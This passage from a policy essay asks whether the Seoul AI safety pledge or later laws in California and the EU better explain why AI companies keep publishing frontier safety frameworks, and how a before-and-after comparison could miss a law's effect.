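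Competition and more capable models explain these changes better than anything in the Seoul text, which called for the opposite. Crediting Seoul with the 2025 frameworks therefore doesn't justify crediting it with the 2026 versions. The pledge may have been enough to get a company to publish a promise on its website, but not enough to stop the company from removing it later.

### Starting a practice and keeping it going

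Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a framework, which was voluntary under the Seoul commitments. Kodama and Chen explain that the company's own commitments then become legally binding, and that the state can fine it for breaking them. The law did not start the practice of publishing frameworks, but it may be why these companies continue it.

A before-and-after comparison can completely miss the effect of a law that keeps an existing practice going. Suppose 12 companies publish frameworks under a pledge, and without a law three of them would drop theirs each year. A law passes, and two years later all 12 still have their frameworks. Only six would have remained without the law, so its effect is six frameworks. Concluding from the unchanged count that the law had no effect assumes that all 12 companies would have kept their frameworks anyway.

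In 2026 that assumption looks doubtful, given how many companies weakened their promises to pause. Over the same period, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. One might expect both changes from a law that requires a detailed framework but largely lets the company decide what to promise. The prospect of a fine also gives a company a reason to commit to less. There is no direct evidence that this led to the weaker pause commitments, and Anthropic gave a different reason for weakening its own.

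The law may also be keeping in place a different document from the one companies wrote because of the pledge. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its older policy, and OpenAI published a similar governance framework the following May. A company could maintain the compliance document as the law requires while rewriting or abandoning the voluntary one. Anyone counting frameworks before and after the law therefore needs to specify which kind they are counting.

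Seoul and the laws are not fully separate causes either. Zhang and colleagues write that company frameworks informed the rules in the EU, California and New York. If Seoul helped make frameworks normal, and legislators found it easier to require something that a dozen companies already did, then Seoul contributed to the laws that have since taken over from it. In that case, the laws would have been weaker without Seoul and might not have produced the same frameworks a year later. But the three frameworks from before Seoul may have been enough of a model for legislators.

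Smaller signatories offer a way to check whether the law is sustaining the practice. Magic and Cohere probably fall below California's revenue threshold, so the pledge is still their main outside reason to have a framework. If they let their frameworks go out of date while the companies subject to the law keep revising theirs, the law is probably the reason for those revisions. The comparison is weak because small companies also have fewer staff to update documents.

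The law could also start the practice at companies where the pledge failed. Zhipu (Z.ai) had indicated by December 2025 that it was developing a plan for existential risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Mistral is based in France, so it can't easily avoid EU law. If Mistral publishes its first framework now, well over a year after the Seoul deadline, the EU's rules will be a much better explanation than the pledge it signed in 2024.
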